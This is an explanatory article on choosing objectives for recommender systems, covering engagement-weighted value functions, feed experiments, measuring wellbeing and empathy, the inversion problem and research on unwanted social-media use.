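# Optimising recommender systems for wellbeing and for observable behaviour

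## How a recommender system is given a goal

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each user. Social networks, news aggregators, streaming services, online shops and advertisers use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. It has to pick from a very large stock of items based on what the user and other users with similar habits did before.

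To decide what to show, a recommender system needs a quantity to maximise, and people have to choose that quantity. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a list of harms to avoid cannot replace it. A news app that keeps out every false story still has to put some true story first. Designers can aim at things that a device or institution records, such as time on an app, hours slept or a test score. They can also aim at states that nobody records directly, such as wellbeing and empathy, which researchers infer from people's answers and behaviour. The same process turns either kind of goal into recommendations.

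### One feed request

X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its For You feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In its notes to a release that May, X (2026) describes what happens each time a user opens the feed.

The system first loads the user's recent actions (what they liked, answered or shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, taking recent ones from followed accounts and finding others across the whole network through a similarity search. For this search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked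 or muted accounts.

For each remaining post, a transformer (the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots) estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions. Most are forms of engagement, meaning a user's recorded actions on an item, such as a like, reply, repost, click or video view. Four express displeasure: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and filing a report.

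The next step turns fifteen numbers into one. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

This formula is the value function. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post that seems likely to provoke a block gets a lower score. The system then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and selects the posts with the highest scores. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

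The user then responds or scrolls past. The system adds these reactions to the history it uses for the next request, and they become training data for later versions of the prediction model. A recommender therefore learns mostly from reactions to items it selected, which makes its records hard to interpret. Suppose a feed scores posts on predicted engagement plus quality. A low-quality post is shown only if its predicted engagement is high, so quality and engagement will look more negatively correlated among the posts people saw than they are among all available posts. Anyone who wants to change the weights on engagement and quality has to use data influenced by the old weights.

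### What the weights decide

A recommender system's goal is usually a weighted sum of predicted user behaviours. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a leaked TikTok formula that adds the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to the predicted playing time, each multiplied by a weight.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. A video app predicts the chance that a viewer will click on each video and the chance that the viewer, if asked afterwards, would call it worth their time. The weight on clicks is 1 throughout.

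| Item | P(click) | P("worth my time") | Score with survey weight 0.2 | Score with survey weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Language lesson | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

With a survey weight of 0.2, the clip scores 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.34 and ranks first. The two items tie at a weight of 0.375, and at 0.5 the lesson ranks first. The videos, the viewer and the predictions are the same in each case. Only the ratio between the weights affects the order, so multiplying both by ten would not change it.

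Milli and colleagues derived the best weights for survey answers and other behaviours in a simplified case with one user and two producers. They defined the best weights as those most likely to rank the item the user values more above the other. Each weight should be proportional to how well the behaviour separates the more valued item from the less valued one, divided by the variance of the error in predicting that behaviour. A survey answer may track value much better than a click does but still warrant only a modest weight if the model predicts survey answers badly.

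According to Milli and colleagues, employees generally choose weights using test results, user surveys and their own judgement, rather than such a formula. They also change the weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter had already updated its published weights once by the time the Institute analysed them. Even a company that cares only about retention (whether users keep coming back) has no agreed method for setting weights, for reasons given in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Testing weights by experiment takes many large, long trials, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations. Estimating them from past records is more precise but mixes up the effect of an action with the characteristics of the people who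 take it. The full formula also often has hundreds of further terms.

### Four levels of maximising

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels, drawing on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms.

| Level | What the company does with the measure | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets it as a target for a team or the whole firm | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
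| Long comparison with a holdout group | Judges a team's work over 6 to 12 months | Change in views, daily users, quality |
| Launch test | Decides whether to release a feature, after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views, quality |
| Value function | Ranks items for one user at one moment | Predicted click, predicted quality |

Launch tests and holdout comparisons both choose at random who gets a change and who does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike beforehand in age, mood, habits and everything else, measured or not, so a later gap that is too big to be chance must come from the change. In a holdout comparison, which runs for longer, the company releases its changes to everyone except a randomly chosen few and keeps comparing the two groups.

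The levels can conflict. Facebook once removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, mainly terms that push down clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with views up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A launch test would probably have led Facebook to drop terms that the two-year comparison supported keeping.

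A goal like wellbeing is even harder to translate into a formula. A company can adopt it as a goal, and YouTube lists long-term viewer satisfaction among the goals of its recommendation system. But the value function needs a number for each user and item at the time of ranking, and a model can learn to predict only what the records contain. The records include clicks and some survey answers about particular videos, but not whether a given post raised someone's wellbeing. Engineers therefore have to use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the real goal, or leave the goal out of the formula.

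Launch tests have difficulty detecting effects on wellbeing because the effects are usually small. Researchers usually state effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely values vary across people. If answers to a life-satisfaction question have an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 SD moves the average by a tenth of a point. This unit allows comparison between measures with different scales, but it does not show whether a change is worth having. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, even after one to six months. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and 25 times as many for 0.01 SD. All of them have to answer a survey, whereas clicks are recorded automatically. An internal Facebook document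 from 2020 called measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

So a firm can sincerely aim to improve wellbeing while basing its weekly release decisions and its ranking formula on other quantities. The small measured effects do not prove that ranking has little effect on people's lives, because experiments that compare individual users miss effects that reach everybody at once, such as publishers changing what they produce to suit the formula.

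### What ranking by predicted engagement does to use

The effect of ranking on use is much easier to see. The best evidence comes from experiments in which several platforms gave randomly chosen users a wholly or mostly chronological feed, with the newest posts first.

Facebook did so in 2018. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the trial stopped. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran a longer trial with consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Over three months, time spent dropped by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. According to a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people with the ordinary feed spent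 73% more time than the average monthly user in the US, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. These figures imply a fall of about 21% and show that the volunteers were heavy users to begin with.

Twitter has the longest record. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*). *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) used data from November 2021 and found that users with ranked timelines saw more posts in total. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on this work, report that the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

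The figures of 3%, 20% and 38% do not establish that the effect grows with time, because the trials differ in platform, year and measure (posts seen or minutes spent). Every trial also changed more than the order of posts. The ordinary feeds used many terms besides predicted engagement, and the chronological ones typically kept some quality filters and rules about variety. On Twitter, the ranked feed also included posts from accounts the user did not follow, so more posts were available to its users. On Facebook, the chronological feed carried 68.8% more material from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil material, and either difference could affect how long people stay.

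Users in these trials also influence one another. Someone on Twitter's chronological feed still sees what friends on the ranked feed share, and Huszár and colleagues expect this to shrink the measured difference between the groups. They add that Twitter had used this comparison to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing in response to the experiment.

An experiment run without the platform's help found more modest effects. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. The researchers knew which feed each person had used before, so they could study switching the ranking on separately from switching it off. Among people used to the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one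 scored 0.14 SD higher on an index of engagement (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25), and 82% of them used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed put. Among people used to the ranked feed, moving to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, a difference that chance could explain even with about 3,760 people in the comparison.

In their data, people who had the ranking switched on began to follow new kinds of accounts, while people who had it switched off kept following the accounts they already had. A chronological feed introduced after years of ranking is therefore still partly shaped by that ranking. Twitter's holdout group, which had never had a ranked feed, allows a cleaner comparison.

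The results are in the same direction on every platform, although none of them separates the effect of predicted engagement from that of the rest of the formula. Workshop participants also reported that lower use and retention had lasted for months or years in their own long-running experiments. A company considering giving weight to something else therefore has good reason to expect that it would lose users if it removed engagement altogether.

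Platforms have instead changed which predictions go into the sum. Clicks came first. YouTube added watch time in 2012 and later began asking viewers to rate videos so that it could distinguish time they valued from time they regretted. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the same step for Facebook's short videos and reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) quotes the survey question, "How well does this video match your interests?", which viewers answer on a five-point scale.

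## What separates an observable outcome from a latent one

Facebook stores both a viewer's clicks and their ratings of videos. If the company wants clicks, it can measure that outcome directly by counting them. A rating is only evidence of the viewer's interest, which Facebook cannot record directly.

An observable outcome is a result that a person or device can record as an event or quantity. A latent outcome is a state that researchers can only infer from indicators, which are recorded answers or behaviours that they treat as evidence of the state. Stray and colleagues note that anyone who measures such a state relies on a model of how it produces the records, even if they never write the model down. The model can be wrong even if the records contain no errors.

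Three questions help distinguish an observable outcome from a latent one: whether there is an event to record, whether people agree on a standard for judging if a measurement is correct, and whether reports of the outcome can change while the outcome itself stays the same.

| Outcome | Event to record | Agreed standard of correctness | Can the report change while the thing stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
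| Usage | Yes, such as opening an app | Yes, once the company has defined a "view" or a "session" | Hardly, for logs; easily, for people's own estimates |
| Hours slept | Yes, falling asleep and waking | Yes, a recording in a sleep laboratory | Somewhat, for wristbands; easily, for memory |
| Learning | Only the answers to a test | Yes for each question, less so for the choice of questions | Yes, through guessing or drilling |
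| Wellbeing | Only the answers to a questionnaire | No | Yes, through wording or mood on the day |
| Empathy | Only answers and some behaviour | No | Yes, through a wish to look fair-minded |

### Usage, sleep and learning

Observable outcomes can be counted from logged events, such as an app opening and closing. The company still has to decide whether a video that starts by itself counts as a view, but after that anyone with the log will get the same total. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, a list of measures for an experiment with alternative feed rankings, includes posts seen, time spent, rates of clicking and sharing, and whether a person used the platform at all in the fourth month. Collecting these requires no effort from participants, whereas the organisers had to limit the number of survey questions because people will answer only so many.

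Whether a number is an outcome or only an indicator depends on the goal. Minutes of use are an outcome for a company that wants usage, but an unreliable indicator for one that wants satisfied users. Stray and colleagues point out that a measure based on reading time will overstate the satisfaction of older people who read more slowly.

Sleep has both observable and latent outcomes. The number of hours slept is observable. A wristband estimates it from movement and pulse, and a laboratory recording of brain activity can show how far off the estimate was. Someone who remembers seven hours after sleeping six is mistaken. Feeling rested is latent, because two people can both sleep seven hours and only one of them wake rested, and no laboratory can correct what either reports. The WHO-5, a five-item wellbeing questionnaire from the World Health Organization, asks about this feeling with the item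 "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". A feed that stopped showing distressing news at midnight might improve answers to that item without increasing the hours slept.

Learning is latent even though tests have right answers, because a score only samples what a person knows. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge planned a quiz of ten recent headlines, some real and some invented, with a fresh set each time. By the binomial formula, someone who would judge 70% of all such headlines correctly has about a 15% chance of scoring five or less on a given set, and about the same chance of scoring nine or ten. Someone who guesses at random will average five. Scores also measure learning less well once much depends on them, because instructors begin teaching to the test.

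An examiner can reduce sampling error by asking more questions. With a hundred questions instead of ten, the typical error in a person's score falls from about 14 percentage points to under 5. Adding questions to a wellbeing survey also averages out careless answers, but however many a researcher adds, there are no known correct answers to check the responses against.

### Accounts of wellbeing

Researchers disagree about what wellbeing is, and therefore about what a questionnaire on it should ask. In *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022), Docherty and Biega sort the competing accounts and their measures.

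On one account, wellbeing consists of pleasant moods and the absence of pain. Researchers measure it by asking how often and how strongly people have felt happy, sad, angry or joyful over some period. Life evaluation is a person's judgement of their own life, which a standard scale measures by how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". Psychologists often combine good moods, few bad moods and satisfaction with life as "subjective wellbeing".

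Flourishing, or eudaimonia, is an idea from Greek philosophy. It means living well by developing one's capacities over a lifetime. It is the hardest of these to define and measure. One review that Docherty and Biega cite found 45 versions of it in the research literature and 63 measures. Docherty and Biega also describe structural accounts, which tie wellbeing to income, housing, discrimination and pollution. These make part of wellbeing easier to record than the psychological accounts do, since rent and air quality can be recorded as numbers, but a feed can do little about either.

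The accounts of wellbeing can conflict over a single recommendation. A demanding language course might spoil someone's evening, leave their satisfaction with life unchanged, and help them flourish. A comedy clip might do the opposite. The choice of questionnaire determines which of these effects count.

The WHO-5 mostly follows the first account. Its statements cover whether, over the past two weeks, people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken rested, and had a daily life full of interesting things. The last is closer to flourishing, but none covers how people judge their life as a whole. The parent of a newborn may score badly on calm, vigour and rest while finding life more worthwhile than ever.

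No standard can settle whether an answer is correct, so researchers look for agreement among answers. They test reliability by checking whether the same person answers similarly a second time and whether differently worded questions get similar replies. They test validity partly by checking whether a questionnaire's results match accepted measures of the same thing and differ from measures of other things. These checks can expose a bad questionnaire, but passing them doesn't fully prove that a questionnaire is good, because two questionnaires may produce matching results for the wrong reason, such as respondents' habit of giving cheerful answers. Stray and colleagues add that wording and context can shift survey results considerably, that people tend to give answers others would approve of, and that demographic groups may answer the same question differently.

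A platform might hope to avoid all this by working out wellbeing from its logs. Docherty and Biega tried the idea on a related condition, internet addiction, for which a questionnaire from 1998 lists eight criteria. They went through the list and asked what each would look like in a platform's usage data. Only two would probably leave a visible trace: needing more and more time online to feel satisfied, and failing repeatedly to cut down. The others include lying to family about one's use, being irritable when offline, and risking a job or relationship. Staying online longer than intended also escapes the log, since the platform seldom knows what the user intended. A diagnosis requires five of the eight, so usage data alone could not support one. (Researchers dispute whether internet addiction is a clinical disorder at all.)

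### Two questions about empathy

Studies of feeds have measured empathy with even fewer questions. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a two-question index about political opponents. Respondents say how far they agree that "I find it difficult to see things from Democrats'/Republicans' point of view" and that "I think it is important to consider the perspective of Democrats/Republicans". Agreeing with the first statement lowers the empathy score, and agreeing with the second raises it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that the experiment enrolled 9,386 people.

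The opposite scoring offers some protection against people who agree with everything, but it can also give people with different attitudes the same score. Suppose answers run from 1 to 5 and the index is their average after reversing the first. Someone who strongly agrees with both statements, finding the other side's view hard to grasp but well worth the effort, gets 1 and 5, an average of 3. Someone with no opinion on either gets 3 and 3, so the index rates the two people as equally empathetic.

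Neither question covers whether respondents share other people's feelings or help them, and both concern only politics. The first asks people to rate their own ability, which they may misjudge. Someone who starts reading the other side's arguments closely may discover how little they had understood and report more difficulty than before, so their score would fall even as their understanding grew. Anyone who wants to seem fair-minded has a reason to agree with the second. The index can still be useful for comparing large random groups, but a ranking change that altered how people like to present themselves could change their scores without making anyone more empathetic.

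### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) makes the best-known argument against relying on behaviour, which may seem a safer guide than fragile questionnaires. It describes a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The pantry keeps milk in stock and orders new foods that the owner turns out to like. The owner also has a weakness for Doritos, which they have managed so far by buying only a few small bags. Because the bags are always emptied, the pantry orders bigger ones, then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to, even though the pantry is excellent at predicting what they will eat.

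The argument behind the story runs as follows.

1. A recommender learns from records of behaviour, and its designers judge it by how well it predicts behaviour.
2. What the designers or users usually want is a mental state, such as satisfaction, or a considered preference.
3. Behaviour departs from such states in systematic ways. People lack self-control, act automatically, and try fewer new things than they would enjoy.
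4. More records of the same behaviour improve the prediction of behaviour, but they do not reveal how far it departs from the mental state.
5. Working back from behaviour to mental state therefore requires a theory of how the one produces the other.

Kleinberg et al. call this working back "inversion" and compare it to sonar. A submarine commander cannot see the surrounding water and knows only how long a sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, the commander needs physics to work out the speed of sound, which varies with the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting a click also requires a theory, although it may look as though it doesn't.

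The argument applies only where the second premise holds. If the owner had wanted a pantry that increases eating, this one would be a success. A company that wants only minutes of use has no inversion problem, because its logs contain that outcome. When the outcome a company wants was never measured, balancing several goals in a weighted sum doesn't solve the problem.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If people's slips were random, they would average out over millions of clicks. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect them to be biased in one direction. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A model that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn these reactions best, and its recommendations will provoke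 more of them. Lerman also distinguishes behaviour from preferences, which may differ between impulse and reflection, and from values, which change slowly and which the feed may reshape. The paper offers a framework but does not estimate the size of the bias on any platform.

The sonar comparison makes the problem look easier to solve than it is. Engineers can test sonar against a rock at a known distance, but nobody has a preference of known strength to test clicks against. Instead, researchers usually ask people what they want under conditions that encourage reflection, and then learn how their behaviour relates to their answers. Statistical models that treat value as a hidden variable build on this idea. But the answers are also behaviour, and Kleinberg et al. acknowledge in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

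Inferring even part of a user's mental state from behaviour can help. Search engineers learned from eye-tracking studies that people click on results near the top of a page even when better ones are further down. They corrected for this habit and improved their rankings, although they still did not know most of what goes on in a searcher's mind.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious approach, which tries to infer motives with language models. A program collects observations of what someone does on a computer, groups those that seem to share a motive or contradict each other, and then groups the resulting interpretations again. Its conclusions were deeper than those of an earlier method but less accurate. On a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for the earlier method, and 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72. In a trial with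 12 people, an assistant that used these conclusions addressed their underlying needs better. However, the approach required observing each participant's computer use for at least four days, which provides far more information than a video app can normally collect.

### The Facebook audit

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) provide direct evidence for the third premise in *Automating Automaticity*. They reasoned that snap decisions carry more prejudice than slow ones. If so, an algorithm trained on snap decisions should favour a user's own social group more than the user would on reflection.

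The researchers first ran an experiment in which 981 people in the US each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, whose names signalled race and gender. The names were attached to real reviews at random, so they carried no information about the films. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. Hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely to do so, on a base of about 18%.

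The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions above the rest, compared with about one position for the other. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no statistically significant favouritism in the choices at either speed, but the algorithm trained on hurried choices again showed more favouritism than the other (3.3 positions against 1.9). The researchers explain that an algorithm averages over similar cases, which removes noise and makes a faint tendency easier to detect. The evidence that haste affects people's own choices comes mainly from the first experiment.

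For the audit, research staff held video calls with 662 US Facebook users, who shared their screens. Staff recorded the order of the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed and the apparent race of the friends who had written them. Participants rated each friend's post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see it). Facebook tended to rank posts higher when people wanted to see them more. But among posts with the same rating, those by friends of the user's own race ranked above those by other friends. The gap was large enough that same-race friends' posts in the bottom quarter of users' ratings ranked nearly as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up.

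The researchers repeated the exercise with 436 of the participants for People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends, and found no detectable favouritism. A separate survey of 300 people supported their proposed explanation, since respondents reported more thought and care when adding a friend than when reacting to a post. Audits in India comparing Hindus and Muslims showed the same pattern for both algorithms.

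Agan and colleagues caution that the two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways besides how deliberately people act, and that outsiders do not know how either works. Participants may also have overstated their interest in posts by friends of other races out of politeness, in which case the feed's ranking may have matched their actual preferences. The researchers respond that participants did not know the topic of the study, and none of 50 mentioned race when asked to guess it. They add that the same politeness should have produced a gap for suggested friends too. This second point is weaker because the survey asked how familiar each suggested friend was, which gives people less reason to be polite. The audit shows a gap between what people say they want and what the feed puts first, and the experiment makes haste a plausible cause.

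### A viewer with two selves

Prejudice can make people's behaviour differ from their preferences, and so can overuse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model overuse mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume a platform that wants to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay, so any failure in the model is not caused by greed.

Start with a viewer who has no lapses of self-control. After each video they want another with probability q, which the authors call the span of the content. The viewer certainly watches the first video, watches a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the average session lasts

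1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q) videos.

Each video gives the viewer a value v and takes time they could have spent on something else worth W. The average net benefit of a session is then (v−W)/(1−q).

In this example, which uses invented numbers, W is 1. A repair tutorial split into many short videos is worth 1.2 per video and has q = 0.9. A single clear tutorial is worth 5 and has q = 0.2, because most viewers leave once they have their answer.

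| Content | Value per video | q | Average videos watched | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many instalments | 1.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| One clear tutorial | 5 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 |

The drawn-out series gets eight times as many views but does the viewer less than half as much good. A platform that ranks by session length will recommend the series, even though the viewer has acted sensibly throughout.

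Now add the second self. The reflective self, which the authors call system 2, decides whether to open the app and when it has had enough. The impulsive self, system 1, reacts faster. With probability p, a video appeals to system 1 and the viewer goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. The authors call p "moreishness", after the pull of one more potato chip. Once system 2 has had enough, the viewer still watches an average of p/(1−p) further videos, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. The totals become

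average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

average net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Moreishness raises the first figure and lowers the second. If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and does not open the app. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, which are also invented values, the figures change as follows.

| Moreishness p | Videos wanted | Videos unwanted | Total watched | Net benefit |
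|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a company made its videos steadily more moreish, viewing would triple and then suddenly fall to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". Viewing peaks exactly where the viewer gains nothing from the visit, and they prove that this holds in general when only moreishness varies.

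The company cannot rely on session length for a timely warning, because an average of five videos could come from the third row of the table or from content with q = 0.8 and no moreishness. At the same value per video, the net benefit is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The company can infer a little more from the viewer's decision to open the app, but only that the viewer expects to gain something or at least break even.

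Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement serves users almost as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best content would hold people for two videos. By their formula, maximising engagement then reduces users' benefit by at most about 0.6, out of a possible 4 or so. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, unlike the chips. Content can also be both moreish and valuable, and then some moreishness leaves users better off.

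This simple model treats every video in a stream as a draw from the same pool, leaves out habits that build up over weeks, and assumes that people can predict how much a visit will benefit them. The paper doesn't measure p and q for a real platform, so it shows that long sessions can mislead but not how often they do. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses a different model, in which system 2 determines whether a person engages with an item and system 1 determines for how long. In that model, the decision to start reflects what the person wants after thinking about it, while the time spent afterwards reflects impulse.

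### Objections

Many economists assume the opposite, that choices reveal preferences. On this view, someone who praises documentaries but watches comedies prefers comedies, because giving up an evening to watch something is better evidence of preference than praising it. Estimates based on choices can also strongly favour personalised ranking. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus than a single bestseller order for everyone, though some people gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. Since economists ordinarily infer that worth from choices, the result will not persuade anyone who doubts that choices show what people want.

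The objection does expose a value judgement. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. accept that automatic responses usually serve people well and sometimes beat deliberate ones, especially in familiar situations. Yet the two-self model counts only system 2's wishes as the person's own. One could reasonably ask why the self that plans a productive evening should always overrule the tired self that enjoys the clips. The mathematics cannot justify that priority, because the model assumes it.

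Revealed preference is hard to apply when people's choices conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are deleting their account are often the platform's heaviest users. Hours of scrolling and the deletion are both choices, and an observer needs some theory of the person to decide which one reflects their preference. Stray and colleagues list further reasons why people choose what they do not prefer, including poor information, coercion and lowered expectations. A person may watch what the feed offers because they no longer expect anything better.

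Others accept that clicks are a poor guide but object to companies deciding what a good life is. Docherty and Biega compare a user who searches for the nearest yoga studio with one who searches for the nearest bar. Nobody can say which search is better for the person without taking a view of how people should live. They also warn that a company would need intimate data about moods, relationships and intentions to model wellbeing accurately, and that this would reduce users' privacy and shift power towards the platform. They think talk of "time well spent" already lets companies treat users' distress as a failure of self-control.

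It is hard for a platform to avoid taking a view on what is good for its users. Search engines already add sources of help to the results when someone searches for suicide, and few people would want them to stop. Opinion is more divided on other cases, such as whether a recommender that can infer an eating disorder should withhold the dieting videos a user has asked for, a question Stray and colleagues raise. A company that ranks purely by clicks has in effect decided to show them. The objection is therefore more about who chooses the platform's idea of what is good, and whether users can see and reject it, than about whether the platform acts on one. Docherty and Biega suggest that designers state openly what they count as living well, involve users in defining it, and sometimes refrain from building a product at all. A similar approach has worked on a small scale in a service, described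 by Stray and colleagues, that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Representatives of the people affected helped to define its ranking formula.

Questionnaires about subjective wellbeing measure how individuals feel about their own lives. Docherty and Biega argue that this focus reflects a Western, individualist idea of the person, whereas other traditions give more weight to duty, obligations to others and social harmony. Someone who gives up a pleasant evening to care for a relative may score lower while doing what they consider living well. A platform that used the same questionnaire in every country would spread one idea of wellbeing.

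The same behaviour can also mean opposite things in different circumstances. Heavy gaming may harm one person but help another cope with stress from elsewhere, and Docherty and Biega doubt that cutting the second person's playing time would help if nothing else in their life changed. Randomly assigning users to two large groups deals with part of this problem, because it keeps such circumstances from explaining an average difference between the groups. But an average can hide the fact that some users gain while others lose, and a good result in one country may not hold where people understand the questions differently.

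## Optimising for usage, sleep and learning

A company that optimises for minutes of use, hours slept or correct answers avoids most of the disputes about what wellbeing is, but it still has to decide whether it wants the figure to rise. Whether it wants more minutes of use depends on the user.

### How much use is unwanted

The model of a viewer with two selves explained how a long session can include videos the viewer would rather have skipped, but not how common such videos are. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimated this with an experiment. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use, participants in the control group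 underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about six minutes a day.

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a habit combined with a lack of self-control. A habit means that use today makes people want more tomorrow, while a lack of self-control means that they use more than they would have chosen in advance. A habit alone can be harmless, as when someone keeps playing the guitar because practice has made it more enjoyable. The researchers therefore tested for each separately.

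To test for habits, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants spent 56 minutes a day, or 39%, less on the apps than the control group. After the payments stopped, they still spent 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Their use should have gone back to normal immediately if they had been responding only to the money.

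To test self-control, the researchers gave a separately chosen group a tool that let them set daily limits for each app. Participants chose their own limits, could change them only from the following day, and in most cases could not override them. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use in the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they were not content with their use.

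Combining both results in a model of how habits build up, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Habits explain why this is so much more than 22. A calculation much simpler than their model gives a similar figure. Each minute that people cut for the bonus led to a further reduction of 19/56, or about 0.34 of a minute, in the next three weeks. The reduction then shrank to 12/19, or about 0.63, of its previous size. If it went on shrinking at that rate, the later reductions would add up to

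0.34 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.92 minutes for each minute cut.

A permanent cut of 22 minutes would then grow to about 42. But this growth is a projection. During the experiment, the effect of the limits declined slightly, which Allcott and colleagues attribute to some loss of motivation. The experiment directly supports the figure of 22 minutes, for volunteers early in the pandemic, while the 48 depends on assumptions about habits. (Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population raises the estimate.)

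This doesn't mean a feed should try to cut everyone's use by a third, because self-control problems affect some people much more than others. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that these problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones. People can also overuse a platform and still be better off with it. The brief puts the loss from unwanted use at roughly $20 billion a year across US users, and cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus.

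Using the apps less did not make people much happier in the short run. The bonus raised an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 SD. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which chance could explain. Participants mainly reported better concentration and less distraction. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not detectably change.

Minutes of use alone cannot distinguish a feature people value from one they struggle to put down, so Allcott and colleagues propose testing whether users would want the feature if they were choosing in advance. Usage logs can help with this if they record more than viewing, such as the limits people set for themselves. A limit set in the morning is better evidence of how much someone meant to watch that evening than the amount they watched.

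### The platforms' own time limits

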